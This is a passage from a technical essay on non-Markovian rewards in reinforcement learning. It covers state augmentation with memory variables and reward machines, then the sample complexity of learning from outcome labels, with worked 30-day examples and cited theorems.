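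The axiom about consumption today rules out the construction with a single terminal reward. If the value of what follows already includes today's consumption, that consumption can't make a further difference between options with equally good futures. Haskell's utilities must therefore count consumption when it occurs, as in the third row of the table. In one version of the 30-day life, each day has an amount of consumption, and the bonus is the amount, if any, by which the last day's consumption exceeds the first day's. If utilities count only the bonus and the consumption still to come, the procedure selects the first day's consumption as the only thing to remember.

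The smallest state may still be large, and the theorem covers only the memory that preferences require. If a past bankruptcy limits what someone can borrow, the state has to record the bankruptcy even if the person doesn't care about it. Haskell assumes that the available choices depend only on the merged state, and enlarges the state if they don't.

### Running totals

The most common memory variable is the reward accumulated so far. It suffices whenever the value is a function of total reward, such as the square root of the number of good days, because the order of the rewards then doesn't matter. Suppose a person with that value must choose between one certain good day and a 60% chance of two. If they have had no good days so far, the certain day has the higher expected value, 1 compared with about 0.85 for the gamble. If they have had nine, the gamble is better, with an expected value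 of about 3.19 compared with 3.16.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this variable stock. They credit it to Bäuerle and Ott, who introduced it in 2011 for a problem about risk, and note that Kreps outlined a similar quantity in 1977. Without discounting, the agent simply adds each reward to the stock. With a discount factor γ, the update is

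stockₜ₊₁ = (stockₜ + rₜ₊₁)/γ.

Dividing by γ expresses past rewards in the units of the next step. At every step t, the starting stock plus the discounted return of the whole run then equals γᵗ × (stockₜ + the return still to come). So an agent that controls the sum in brackets controls the final result, up to the factor γᵗ. If that factor could change which option is better, the state must also include the step number.

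The designer can choose the starting stock, which makes the method more flexible. Bäuerle and Ott wanted to maximize conditional value-at-risk, the average return over the worst outcomes, say the worst 5%. This average can be written as the expectation of a fixed function of the return only after the designer sets a threshold that separates bad outcomes from the rest. The starting stock can encode that threshold.

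*Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) considers problems with finite horizons and deterministic rewards. It proves that for every policy that uses the full history, there is one that uses only the current state, the step number and the accumulated reward, and produces the same probability distribution of total reward. This second policy can choose each action with the first policy's average probability across the histories that share those three values. The result covers every objective that depends only on the distribution of total reward, including cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and distort probabilities.

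Lepel and Barakat also cite a theorem by Bäuerle and Rieder about agents that maximize the expected value of a continuous, increasing function of total reward. Only two kinds of function guarantee that the agent can ignore the reward accumulated so far: affine functions (a constant plus a multiple of the total) and exponential ones. Past reward adds a constant to the value of every continuation if the function is affine, and multiplies it by the same positive number if the function is exponential, such as −exp(−total). Neither change affects how the agent ranks the continuations.

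If there are several kinds of reward, the agent can keep a total for each. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example with two goods, where the value is the smaller of the two totals. The agent first receives 4 units of one good, selected at random, and then chooses 4 more units of either good. An agent that remembers which good it received always picks the other and gets a value of 4, while an agent that sees only its current state picks the wrong good half the time and averages 2.

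Vamplew and Foale point out, as earlier work had not, that an agent with this memory needs rewards for as long as it operates, whereas an ordinary trained agent no longer needs them once it stops learning. That may be impractical for robots whose training relied on thermal cameras or motion-capture sensors. A learned model of the average reward isn't always a good substitute. In the example, the model would record 2 units of each good after the first delivery, and the agent would again average 2. If the agent could take a route that always yields 3 units of each good, that route would be best without the sensors, although the agent could get 4 with them.

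### Weights for objectives with different discount rates

A different kind of memory arises when an agent combines objectives that discount the future at different rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes a person who can work or play each day. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives:

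| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. A person who repeats the calculation each morning will always choose to play that day, so they play forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proved that this problem is general. Suppose the combined preference must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, agree with itself over time, and be indifferent whenever every single objective is. If the objectives can have different discount factors, no Markov reward on the original states, even with its own discount factor, meets these requirements in general. The solution is to remember one weight per objective and update it after each step:

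new weight = old weight × (the objective's discount factor)/(the combined discount factor).

With a combined factor of 1, the weights after the first day are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. On day 2, working forever is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68. Working forever is worth more, so the person now goes to work as planned.

In this example the weights depend only on how many days have passed, so the state could include the day number instead of the weights and the combined value would still be additive. If the discount factors depend on states and actions, as Pitis allows, the weights also depend on earlier states and actions. Storing the full history would then take a number of states that grows exponentially with its length, while storing the weights takes one number per objective. Only the ratios between weights affect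 the choice of action, because multiplying all the weights by the same factor rescales every option equally.

Pitis is less sure that an agent should keep this memory forever, because it gives the first day's preferences authority over all later ones. One alternative is to move the weights part of the way back towards their present-day starting values at every step. In a numerical example where the person gradually comes to value occasional play, keeping 90% of the old weight at each step lowered the resulting plan's value, by the first day's standards, only from 3.200 to 3.105. Forgetting saves memory, but choosing its rate also means taking a view on whose preferences should count.

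### Reward machines

Some values depend on whether events happen in a certain order. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines for such tasks in 2018. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) defines a reward machine as a finite automaton that summarizes the part of the history relevant to reward. It has:

- a finite set of machine states, one of which is the start
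- a set of labels for high-level events, such as "has picked up the card"
- a rule that gives the next machine state from the current one and the latest label
- a rule that gives the reward from the same two inputs.

The running example needs only three machine states, however long the life is: the start, "first day bad" and "first day good". The first label moves the machine from the start to one of the other two states, where it stays. Each good day earns 1, except that a good last day earns 2 in the state "first day bad". The labels must indicate which day is the last.

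*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) describes a laundry task in which a robot must collect dirty clothes from a basket and an access card from another location, run a washing machine, and return the basket and the card. The robot receives a reward at the end and a penalty if it runs the washing machine empty. Its location doesn't show which errands it has finished, so the reward machine's state records them. Pairing the location with this state gives an ordinary Markov decision process, whose number of states is at most the number of locations times the number of reward machine states.

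*Reward Machines* (2020) describes which rewards these machines can express. A machine with one state can express any Markov reward. A machine with more states can express a reward that distinguishes histories only by a finite set of regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. No reward machine can count visits to an environment state without limit, because it would need infinitely many machine states, one for every number. With a finite horizon the count has a limit, so for any value there is a machine that can express it, although that machine may need a separate state for every history.

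Researchers have also extended reward machines to handle chance. An ordinary machine outputs fixed numbers, so it can't represent noisy rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) generalizes the definition to include them. Bourel and colleagues let the transitions between machine states be random, as when a key may need several turns before a door opens.

An older method, described in *Translation Into MDP*, reaches a similar result through logic. The designer writes the conditions for reward as formulas about sequences of states. After each step, the method rewrites the formulas to reflect what just happened, and the new state consists of the original state and the rewritten formulas. These formulas describe what would still have to happen for a reward, instead of listing past events.

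### Habits and running maximums

Economists often use a weighted average of past consumption as a memory variable. In one of Haskell's examples, the habit stock z changes according to

zₜ₊₁ = αzₜ + (1 − α)cₜ,

where cₜ is current consumption and α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly habits change. The person's enjoyment depends on cₜ − zₜ. Suppose α is 0.8 and someone used to consuming 10 units a day moves permanently to 12. Consumption exceeds the habit by 2 on the first day, 1.6 on the second and 1.28 on the third. Two people with very different pasts but the same habit stock will value every future in the same way.

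Small changes to the update rule describe other kinds of dependence on the past. Haskell lets α vary with the state of the world, so habits can form faster in a crisis. For durable goods, the rule becomes zₜ₊₁ = αzₜ + cₜ, and a larger stock increases the enjoyment of current consumption instead of reducing it.

A memory variable can also affect beliefs. Haskell's model of anxiety has a variable that rises after disasters and fades in normal times. It is both the person's subjective probability of another disaster and a direct source of discomfort. Someone who acts cautiously after a disaster might expect another one or feel worse, and observed choices may not reveal which.

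If a value depends on the best moment so far, the agent can keep a running maximum, updated by mₜ₊₁ = max(mₜ, rₜ₊₁). For days rated from 0 to 10, this variable has 11 possible values, however long the life is. A running minimum works the same way for the worst moment. According to the peak–end rule in psychology, people judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end. Computing that judgment requires only a running maximum of intensity and the final moment.

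### Values that need almost the whole record

A value can need a very large memory even if it can be described in one sentence. For example, a 30-day life might be worth 1 if its pattern of good and bad days reads the same backwards, and 0 otherwise. After 15 days there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible histories, and exactly one continuation completes the pattern for each. Given any two of these histories, the continuation that completes one is worth 1 after that history and 0 after the other. The two continuations therefore rank in opposite orders after the two histories, so adding a constant and multiplying by a positive factor can't turn one history's values into the other's. The agent has to remember all 15 days exactly.

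We can see by counting that most values need large memories. There are 2³⁰ possible 30-day lives, so there are 2 to the power 1,073,741,824 ways to give each life a value of 0 or 1. If the memory has at most 500,000 states on any day, its update rule for one day is a table with at most a million entries, one for each memory state and each kind of day. Each entry is one of at most 500,000 next states. Over 30 days, there are therefore at most 500,000 to the power 30 million possible sets of tables, or about 2 to the power 568 million.

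Each set of tables can represent more than one value, because the designer can still choose the rewards. But there are at most 30 million rewards to choose, and sums of D freely chosen rewards can produce at most 2ᴰ different functions whose values are all 0 or 1. The total number of values represented is therefore below 2 to the power 600 million, a vanishingly small fraction of all the values. This shows that values needing only a small memory are rare, but not that human values need a large one, because most of the values counted are arbitrary lists of good and bad lives that nobody would endorse.

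The next table compares some less arbitrary values. Each of the 30 days has a rating from 0 to 10, and the ratings don't affect what can happen next. The right-hand column gives the number of groups of histories that the agent must distinguish after 15 days, if histories in the same group may differ in value by a constant.

| Value of the life | Groups after 15 days |
|---|---|
| Sum of the ratings | 1 |
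| Sum of the ratings, plus 1 if the last day is better than the first | 11 |
| Rating of the best day | 11 |
| Square root of the sum | 151 |
| The 15th-lowest rating, a form of median | 3,268,760 |
| 1 if the ratings read the same backwards, otherwise 0 | about 4.2 quadrillion |

The median needs so many because the second half of the life can make any rating from the first half the 15th-lowest overall. If all fifteen later days are rated 10, the median is the highest rating from the first half. If some of them are rated 0 instead, the median can be a lower rating from that half. The agent must therefore remember how often each rating occurred, but it can forget the order.

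These numbers are facts about the values, and a person's choices can provide evidence about the numbers. Someone with the value U should care about moving a good day from day 29 to day 30 if day 1 was bad, and should be indifferent if day 1 was good. Changing day 2 should make no difference to this choice. An experiment that found day 2 mattered too would refute the hypothesis that the person needs to remember only the first day.

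### The case for augmentation as a routine method

Adding a smaller memory to the state, like adding the full history, involves no approximation. *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (2026) proves that if a policy uses a finite memory, pairing the original state with that memory gives a Markov process with exactly the same expected discounted return.

State augmentation also fits the usual meaning of "state". By Sutton and Barto's definition, a state that omits something relevant to the reward is incomplete. In chess, for example, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so the value of a position depends on more than the board. Chess programs therefore keep a counter of these moves, and nobody considers the counter a trick or thinks that chess has an unusual kind of value because of it.

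Any agent that acts well on a value that depends on the past needs the memory that augmentation adds to the state, whether or not its designer uses rewards. Augmentation therefore doesn't just hide the difficulty by moving it from the reward into the state. Suppose the values of continuations after two histories differ by more than a constant and a positive scale factor, and that the choice of continuation still matters after both. Then there are two gambles over continuations such that the first is strictly better after one history and the second is strictly better after the other. An agent that can't tell the histories apart will sometimes choose the worse gamble. For example, someone who wants the last day to be better than the first has to remember how the first day went.

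This argument assumes that the agent might face any choice between continuations. In a particular environment, the agent may need less memory. Vamplew and Foale note that a policy can ignore accumulated reward if the total is the same every time the agent reaches a given state, as can happen in a deterministic environment. The memory that a value requires is therefore an upper limit on what an agent needs in any one environment with Markov transitions, and less is often enough.

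## Can the augmented problem be learned from a feasible amount of experience?

A memory variable records what an agent needs to keep track of, but the agent may still have to learn by trial which actions lead to good results. Its sample complexity is the number of trajectories it needs to find a near-optimal policy. Adding the history to the state does not limit this number, which depends on the value being optimized and on how much of each result the agent observes.

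### Three problems that look alike

Suppose that on each of 30 days a person chooses between two activities. One makes the day good and the other makes it bad, and the right choice varies from day to day. The person can repeat the 30 days as often as necessary, but at first doesn't know which activities are right. Here are three versions of the task:

- The value is the number of good days, and the person sees each evening whether the day was good. One run is enough, because a bad day shows that the other activity was right.
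- The value is the number of good days, but the person sees only the total after day 30. A total of 17 doesn't reveal which 17 days were good. But changing one day's activity raises or lowers the total by 1, so a starting run and 30 runs that each change one day are enough.
- The value is 1 if all 30 days are good and 0 otherwise, and the person sees only this number after day 30. Changing one day's activity almost always turns one 0 into another 0. The person may have to try nearly all 2³⁰ combinations, which is more than a billion.

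An outcome label is a single score for the whole trajectory, which the learner sees only at the end. Replacing daily results with an outcome label raised the number of runs the learner needed from 1 to 31, and then replacing the additive value with a non-additive one raised it to about a billion.

State augmentation makes these problems easy to confuse. If the state is the full history, the label of 0 or 1 becomes a Markov reward on day 30, and the learner observes a reward of zero on every earlier day. The problem now has an additive value and visible per-step rewards, so every theorem about such problems applies to it. But the bounds in those theorems depend on the number of states, which is now exponential in the horizon.

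### Searching for an arbitrary terminal reward

In a deterministic environment with A actions at each step and horizon H, a trajectory is a sequence of H actions, so there are Aᴴ trajectories. If the terminal reward can be any function of the sequence, a learner cannot infer the value of one sequence from the values of others.

Suppose that, with A actions and H steps, one of the Aᴴ action sequences has value 1, the others have value 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Each failure rules out only the sequence tried. A learner that never repeats a sequence therefore has an n/Aᴴ chance of success within n attempts, whatever order it tries them in, and needs (Aᴴ + 1)/2 attempts on average. With two actions and 30 steps, that is about 537 million attempts, or 17 years at one per second.

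Trying every sequence once is also enough if the labels are exact, so the number of attempts needed is of order Aᴴ. If the labels are noisy, the learner has to estimate the value of each sequence separately by trying it repeatedly. With labels between 0 and 1 and a permitted error of ε, this takes on the order of Aᴴ/ε² attempts.

Dynamic programming in the earlier sections avoided this search because the designer already knew U and could work backwards from it. When U is unknown, the learner has to fill in the same full-history table from experience, one trajectory at a time. This is an unrealistic worst case, but a learner needs some restriction on what U can be in order to do better.

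### The price of seeing only a total

Additivity is one such restriction. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) measures how much it helps when the learner sees only outcome labels. The offline learner receives a fixed set of n trajectories and can't collect more. Each step has an unknown average reward between 0 and 1, and each trajectory has one label between 0 and H whose average is the total reward. The aim is to find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best.

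Their algorithm looks for per-step rewards whose sums fit the labels, and it uses low estimates of value where data are scarce. If the data cover the best policy well, it needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ren and Xie proved that no algorithm can improve on this order in general. They cite an earlier lower bound of order H³/ε² for the case where per-step rewards are visible.

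The lower bound for outcome labels uses an environment like the 30-day example, with one state per step and two actions. The right action has an average reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the wrong one (1 − Δ)/2, where Δ is small. The data come from choosing actions at random. The label is either H or 0, and the probability of H is the average total reward for the actions taken, divided by H. Each right action therefore makes a label of H slightly more likely.

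The formal proof uses an inequality from information theory, but a simple comparison gives the same rate:

1. To find the right action for one day, the learner compares the average label of the trajectories that used each action. The true difference is Δ.
2. The labels are 0 and H about equally often, so their standard deviation is about H/2. The difference between two averages, each over n/2 labels, has a standard deviation of about H/√n.
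3. If Δ is about that size, the learner chooses wrongly on a fixed share of the H days. Each error costs Δ, so the total loss is of order H × H/√n = H²/√n.
4. Setting this loss equal to ε gives n = H⁴/ε².

The same calculation applies to other kinds of feedback in this environment. The values in the last column leave out constant factors and are calculated with H = 30 and ε = 3, which is a tenth of the highest possible total.

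| What the learner sees | Standard deviation | Order of n | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each day's reward, 0 or 1 | 1/2 | H²/ε² | 100 |
| The sum of those rewards | √H/2 | H³/ε² | 3,000 |
| A label of 0 or H | H/2 | H⁴/ε² | 90,000 |

Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of H, from H³ to H⁴, to compressing H rewards into one label, and they point out that their environment has no transitions to learn. But in this environment, visible daily rewards need only H²/ε² trajectories, so the H³/ε² bound must come from a different, harder one. The first and last rows of the table differ by two factors of H. One seems to come from adding up the rewards, and the other from the coarseness of a pass-or-fail label. A designer who can collect graded totals instead of pass-or-fail labels may therefore save a good deal of data.

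Often the only feedback is which of two trajectories someone prefers. Ren and Xie extend their upper bound to such comparisons, assuming that the probability of preferring a trajectory is a logistic function of γ times the difference in totals. They describe the rate as the same up to constants of the preference model, but one of those constants multiplies the number of trajectories by roughly 2e^(γH)/γ² when γH is large. With H = 30, the factor is about 20 trillion for γ = 1 and about 9,000 (computed exactly) for γ = 1/30. It is so much larger for γ = 1 because people almost always choose a trajectory that is far better than the other, so their choices give little information about how much better it is. Since this is an upper bound, a learner may need fewer comparisons.

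### When every step has to succeed

The 0-or-1 value from the start of this section also comes from Ren and Xie, who call it the all-success objective. Exactly one of the two actions succeeds at each step, and the trajectory is worth 1 only if every step succeeds. The list of right actions is like the code of a combination lock. With n trajectories of random choices, they proved that every learner has some code for which its expected loss is at least

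¼ × (1 − n × 2^(1−H)).

With H = 30 and 268 million trajectories, the guaranteed loss is still 1/8, although the best policy scores 1.

The proof compares two possible codes. A trajectory's label differs between them only if the trajectory matches one of the codes, which has probability 2^(1−H). The chance that at least one of n trajectories does so is therefore at most n × 2^(1−H). If none does, the data cannot distinguish the codes, and a learner that does well on one must do badly on the other, so it is wrong at least half the time for one of them. A policy that favors a wrong action at any step opens the lock at most half the time. Multiplying these two halves gives the ¼.

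Yet computing this value takes only one bit of memory, which records whether any step has failed so far. By the standards of the previous section, it is one of the simplest non-additive values. A value that needs little memory can still be hard to learn, because the learner can't update the bit without knowing which actions succeed. A reward machine has the same limitation, because someone or something has to supply its labels.

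The number of runs a learner needs to find the whole 30-day code depends greatly on how much the learner sees, as the table shows.

| What the learner sees | If it chooses its own actions | If the actions are random |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each day succeeded | 1 | 1 |
| The day of the first failure | at most 30 | 537 million on average |
| Whether all 30 days succeeded | 537 million on average | 1.07 billion on average |

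Seeing the memory bit after each day is the same as seeing the day of the first failure. A learner that chooses its own actions can then solve the code one day at a time, because each failure reveals one more right action and the next run can get past that day. Learning from random runs is much slower, because a run provides information about day 30 only if the first 29 choices all happened to be right.

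### Coverage

Random data fail here because they almost never resemble good behavior. Coverage is the standard measure of this resemblance. At each step, a good policy has some probability of visiting a given state and taking a given action, and so does the data-collecting policy. The coverage coefficient, C, is the largest ratio of the first probability to the second over all steps, states and actions. If C is 2, everything the good policy does appears in the data at least half as often. Ren and Xie's upper bound for additive values is really of order H⁴C/ε², and C was 2 in their lower-bound environment.

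A similar ratio compares whole trajectories, and it can be exponentially larger. The obvious analysis of outcome labels uses the larger ratio, since the labels describe whole trajectories. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that for additive values the smaller one is enough. Their method has three steps:

1. Use half of the data to find the per-step rewards whose sums best fit the labels.
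2. Attach these estimated rewards to the trajectories in the other half.
3. Run any offline algorithm designed for per-step rewards.

If totals lie between 0 and 1, the error from estimating the rewards is at most of order √(H³ × C × log M/n), where M is the number of candidate reward functions and C is the worst coverage coefficient over all the policies the algorithm might choose. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome labels are statistically no harder to learn from than step-by-step labels, apart from powers of H. They are motivated by the training of language models to reason, where developers have invested heavily in human checks of individual steps. They suggest that if those checks work better in practice, the advantage probably comes from the algorithms, not from a lack of information in the outcomes.

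Estimated rewards can fit every total in the data and still be wrong at individual steps, because errors at different steps can cancel. The proof handles this with a version of the exchange test. Suppose two beginnings lead to the same state, and the data contain each of them followed by several continuations. If the errors cancel in every observed combination, both beginnings have the same error and every continuation has the opposite one. The errors therefore also cancel when a new policy combines a beginning and a continuation that never occurred together in the data. Jia and colleagues extend this reasoning from exact cancellation to small errors, and from one state to all the states along a trajectory.

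This reasoning only applies to beginnings that share a state. When the state is the full history, no two different beginnings share one, so there is nothing to exchange. The coverage coefficient measures the same loss. Suppose the data come from random choices between two activities and the good policy always chooses the right one. If the state is only the day number, the right activity has probability 1 under the good policy and ½ in the data, so the ratio is 2 on every day. If the state is the full history, the good policy's history through day t has probability 1 under that policy but only 2⁻ᵗ in the data, so the ratio is 2ᵗ. The table adds two states with one bit of memory.

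| Day | Day number only | Plus whether day 1 was good | Plus whether any day has failed | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 2 | 4 | 1,073,741,824 | 1,073,741,824 |

With C equal to 2³⁰, the theorems of Ren and Xie and of Jia and colleagues still hold, but their guarantees are no better than trying every sequence. The number of candidate reward functions, M, adds to the problem. If each reward can take ten values, log M is about 138 for rewards that depend on the day and the activity, and about 2.5 billion for a terminal reward that depends on the full history. Jia and colleagues mention the coverage problem. When a language model writes text, its state is usually all the text so far, so the coverage of states and actions is essentially the coverage of whole trajectories.

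The two one-bit memories in the table have very different coverage. Half of all random runs have a good first day, so the data contain many examples of both values of the bit that records it. But almost no random run reaches day 30 without a failure. The size of a memory matters less here than how often the memory states a good policy would reach appear in the data.

Better data can remove the problem even with full histories. If the person who produced the data chose the right activity 95% of the time, the good policy's 30-day trajectory has probability 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21, and the coverage coefficient is 4.7 instead of a billion. Full-history states are therefore a much smaller obstacle for a learner that improves on already good behavior than for one that starts from scratch.

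### Advantages as per-step rewards

Jia and colleagues also studied a way to turn outcomes into per-step rewards. Suppose the learner can restart the process from any point and observe how a fixed policy μ does from there. Let Q be the expected result of taking a given action in a state and then following μ, and let V be the expected result of following μ from that state. The action's advantage, Q − V, measures how much better the action is than μ's average choice.

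A learner can use the advantages of any policy μ as its per-step rewards without changing which policies are optimal. For every policy π, the expected sum of μ's advantages along π's trajectories equals π's expected value minus μ's. Since μ's expected value doesn't depend on π, the same policies maximize both the expected sum of advantages and the expected value.

Using Q itself as the reward can fail, because Q includes the results of later steps and the sum then counts them more than once. Suppose a person can have 0.6 today and nothing tomorrow, or nothing today and 0.5 tomorrow. The first option is better, but its Q values are 0.6 and 0, which sum to 0.6, while those of the second are 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 1. An agent that maximizes the sum of Q values therefore chooses the second. Using advantages avoids this error. If μ takes the second option, the advantage today is 0.1 for the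 first option and 0 for the second, and all of tomorrow's advantages are 0, so the first option has the larger sum. Jia and colleagues give an example in which using Q leads to a value at least 1/3 below the best achievable.

The theorem about advantages also holds for full-history states, so it covers every trajectory value with a finite horizon, but it doesn't make the advantages easy to estimate. If μ chooses at random in the 30-day code, it completes the code with probability 2⁻²⁹ after the right activity on day 1 and probability 0 after the wrong one. The learner would need hundreds of millions of restarts to notice the difference. If μ chooses correctly 95% of the time, the two probabilities are about 0.23 and 0, and a few dozen restarts are enough.

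### Learners that choose their own trajectories

An online learner collects its own data, so it need not be limited by poor coverage in an existing dataset. For such learners, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, replace coverage with coverability, which is the coverage coefficient that the best possible data distribution would achieve against every policy the learner might consider. With totals between 0 and 1 and an additive value, their algorithm needs on the order of C × H³/ε² trajectories, where C is now the coverability. The bound also includes a factor for the complexity of the candidate reward and value functions. It is about a factor of H larger than the corresponding bound for visible per-step rewards.

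The algorithm estimates rewards and values together and favors optimistic estimates, which lead it to try actions whose results are still uncertain. Chen and colleagues show that a simpler learner, which first fits rewards to its past labels and then plans, can keep returning to situations where it learns nothing new and, in the worst case, never find a good policy.

In the 30-day code, coverability explains why seeing the memory bit helps an active learner so much. If the state consists of the day number and this bit, each day has only four combinations of bit and activity, and data that contain all four equally often give a coefficient of at most 4. If the state is the full history, day 30 has 2³⁰ combinations of history and activity, and some policy reaches each one with certainty. Data that contain them all equally often contain each with a frequency of only 2⁻³⁰, so the coverability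 is 2³⁰. Choosing its own actions doesn't help a learner whose states are full histories and whose terminal reward could be anything.

Additive values can also be exponentially hard to learn. Chen and colleagues constructed two-step problems in which the transitions are known and the rewards depend on d unknown numbers. A learner that sees the reward at each step needs on the order of d²/ε² trajectories, while one that sees only outcome labels needs exponentially many in d.

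A simplified example shows how adding two rewards can hide information. Each action is a direction in d-dimensional space, and one unknown direction is the target. Let z be the cosine of the angle between the chosen direction and the target, minus ½. The first step's reward is z, and the second step's is −z if z is negative and 0 otherwise. A learner who sees the first reward can find the target in about d attempts, because z is a linear function of the target's coordinates. The total is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is 0 unless the chosen direction is within 60 degrees of the target. In 100 dimensions, only about one direction in 20 million is that close.

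This result is compatible with the coverability bound, because coverability is large when the set of directions is unlimited. The learner with visible rewards succeeded only because it could use a simple formula for z. With outcome labels, the learner still has access to the value, but the formula may no longer be simple.

### Scores with a known structure

The earliest of these results relied on simple formulas for the whole trajectory. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies a learner that sees only the total reward of each trajectory. One motivating example is a self-driving car, because a person can score a whole drive more easily than every moment of it. With S states and A actions, there are S × A unknown average rewards. Each trajectory gives one equation, in which the observed total equals the sum of each state–action pair's average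 reward times its number of visits, plus noise. Least squares can estimate all the rewards from enough varied trajectories.

Efroni and colleagues measured performance by regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over K trajectories. When transitions are unknown and S × A is at least H, their practical algorithm has regret of order S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per trajectory therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. But the bound grows with S², and S is exponential in H when each state records the full history.

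They left more complex scores to later work. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, studied the case where the learner sees only success or failure at the end, such as whether a robot folded a pile of clothes properly. They assumed that the probability of success is a logistic function of a weighted sum of d known features of the trajectory, with unknown weights. Even if each feature is itself a sum over steps, the best policy may depend on the past, because the logistic function is neither affine nor exponential.

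Chatterji and colleagues proved that regret over N trajectories grows as √N and polynomially in H, S, A and d. The learner has to plan with a value that isn't additive, and their general algorithm may be slow to run. They also give a faster algorithm with somewhat higher regret, which requires further assumptions about the features and how well the learner can explore them.

Their bound also contains a factor of √κ, where κ is large if the logistic curve is nearly flat for some trajectories. This factor explains why their result is consistent with the all-success objective requiring an exponential amount of experience. A logistic model can approximate that objective by setting the log-odds of success to 4 × (good days − 29.5). The probability of success is then about 88% with 30 good days and 12% with 29. But with no good days the log-odds are −118, and κ is more than 10⁵¹. The bound is still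 polynomial in the number of features, but it is useless for any realistic number of trajectories.

A milder penalty for mistakes makes the problem much easier. Suppose each wrong activity multiplies the probability of final success by 0.9 instead of 0. Random runs then succeed about 21% of the time. For any day, the success rate is about 22.6% with the right activity and 20.3% with the wrong one. With 10,000 pass-or-fail labels, the standard error of this difference is about 0.8 percentage points, so the learner will usually identify the right activity on all 30 days.

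Ren and Xie measure this loss of information with a ratio. For two candidate sets of per-step rewards, they add up the average squared difference between the rewards at each step, then divide the total by the average squared difference between the resulting outcomes. A large ratio means that very different rewards produce nearly the same labels. In the 30-day example, for two codes that differ on every day, the ratio is 1 when the value is the number of good days and about 16 billion under the all-success objective.

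Ren and Xie can also handle some non-additive values with a polynomial number of trajectories if the largest such ratio is moderate. The rule for combining the step rewards must be known and have the affine form from the previous section, with multipliers between 0 and 1. Their bound also depends on a second ratio, which measures how well dynamic programming calculations preserve differences in reward.

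The running example is also easy to learn from outcome labels if the learner knows its structure. Suppose the learner doesn't know which activities are right in the 30-day version, which has a bonus for a last day better than the first. If each day's activity is coded as 0 or 1, the value is a constant, plus each day's activity times its own coefficient, plus another coefficient times the product of the activities on days 1 and 30. There are 32 unknown numbers, so 32 suitably varied runs with exact labels are enough to determine the value of all 2³⁰ lives.

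If the learner knows that days interact in pairs but not which pairs, it must estimate 466 coefficients, including one for each of the 435 pairs. If any set of days might interact, there is one coefficient for each of the 2³⁰ sets, and the learner needs as many runs as there are possible lives.

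## Does experience with one history carry over to another?

When each state is a full history, a learner faces exponentially many states, and in the hardest problems discussed so far it treated each one as new. But two lives that differ only on day 2 may be alike in every way that matters later. How much the learner can carry over from one to the other depends on how it represents them.

### Histories form a tree

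In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent can return to a state, and different paths can lead to the same state. When each state is a full history, no state recurs within a run, because every step makes the history longer. Only one path leads to each state, because a history's only possible predecessor is the same history without its last step. In *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator*, Wang and Li (2025) order histories by placing each one after its initial segments, which produces a tree whose branches never rejoin.

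A table-based learner such as Q-learning keeps a separate estimate for each pair of state and action, and each experience changes only one of them. Suppose a person again chooses between two activities on each of 30 days, and the value is the number of good days, plus 1 if day 30 is better than day 1. On day 15, reading makes the day good and watching television makes it bad. There are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible records of the days before day 15, so a table with full-history states stores this fact in 16,384 places. There are about 537 million possible records of the days before day 30. After a million lives of random choices, the chance that the next random life reaches day 30 with a record the learner has seen before is below 0.2%.

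The learner also can't join the good beginning of one trajectory to the good ending of another, because different histories never lead to the same state, where their endings could be swapped.

A learner can regain this reuse in three ways. The first is to use a smaller memory variable, so that different histories lead to the same state. In the example, a learner that remembers only the day number and the first day has to learn what reading does on day 15 twice, instead of 16,384 times. The second is to learn how the environment behaves separately from what the learner remembers. The third is to use a function approximator, such as a neural network, which gives similar estimates for similar histories.

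### Learning the environment once

Even learning it twice is unnecessary, because the first day has no influence on what reading does on day 15. It affects only the value. If s is the original state, q the memory variable and a the action, the probabilities split into two factors:

P(s′, q′ | s, q, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(q′ | q, s′).

The first factor doesn't contain q, so any experience of the environment is informative for every value of the memory. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025) point out in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* that a learner wastes experience if it treats each pair (s, q) as a single opaque state.

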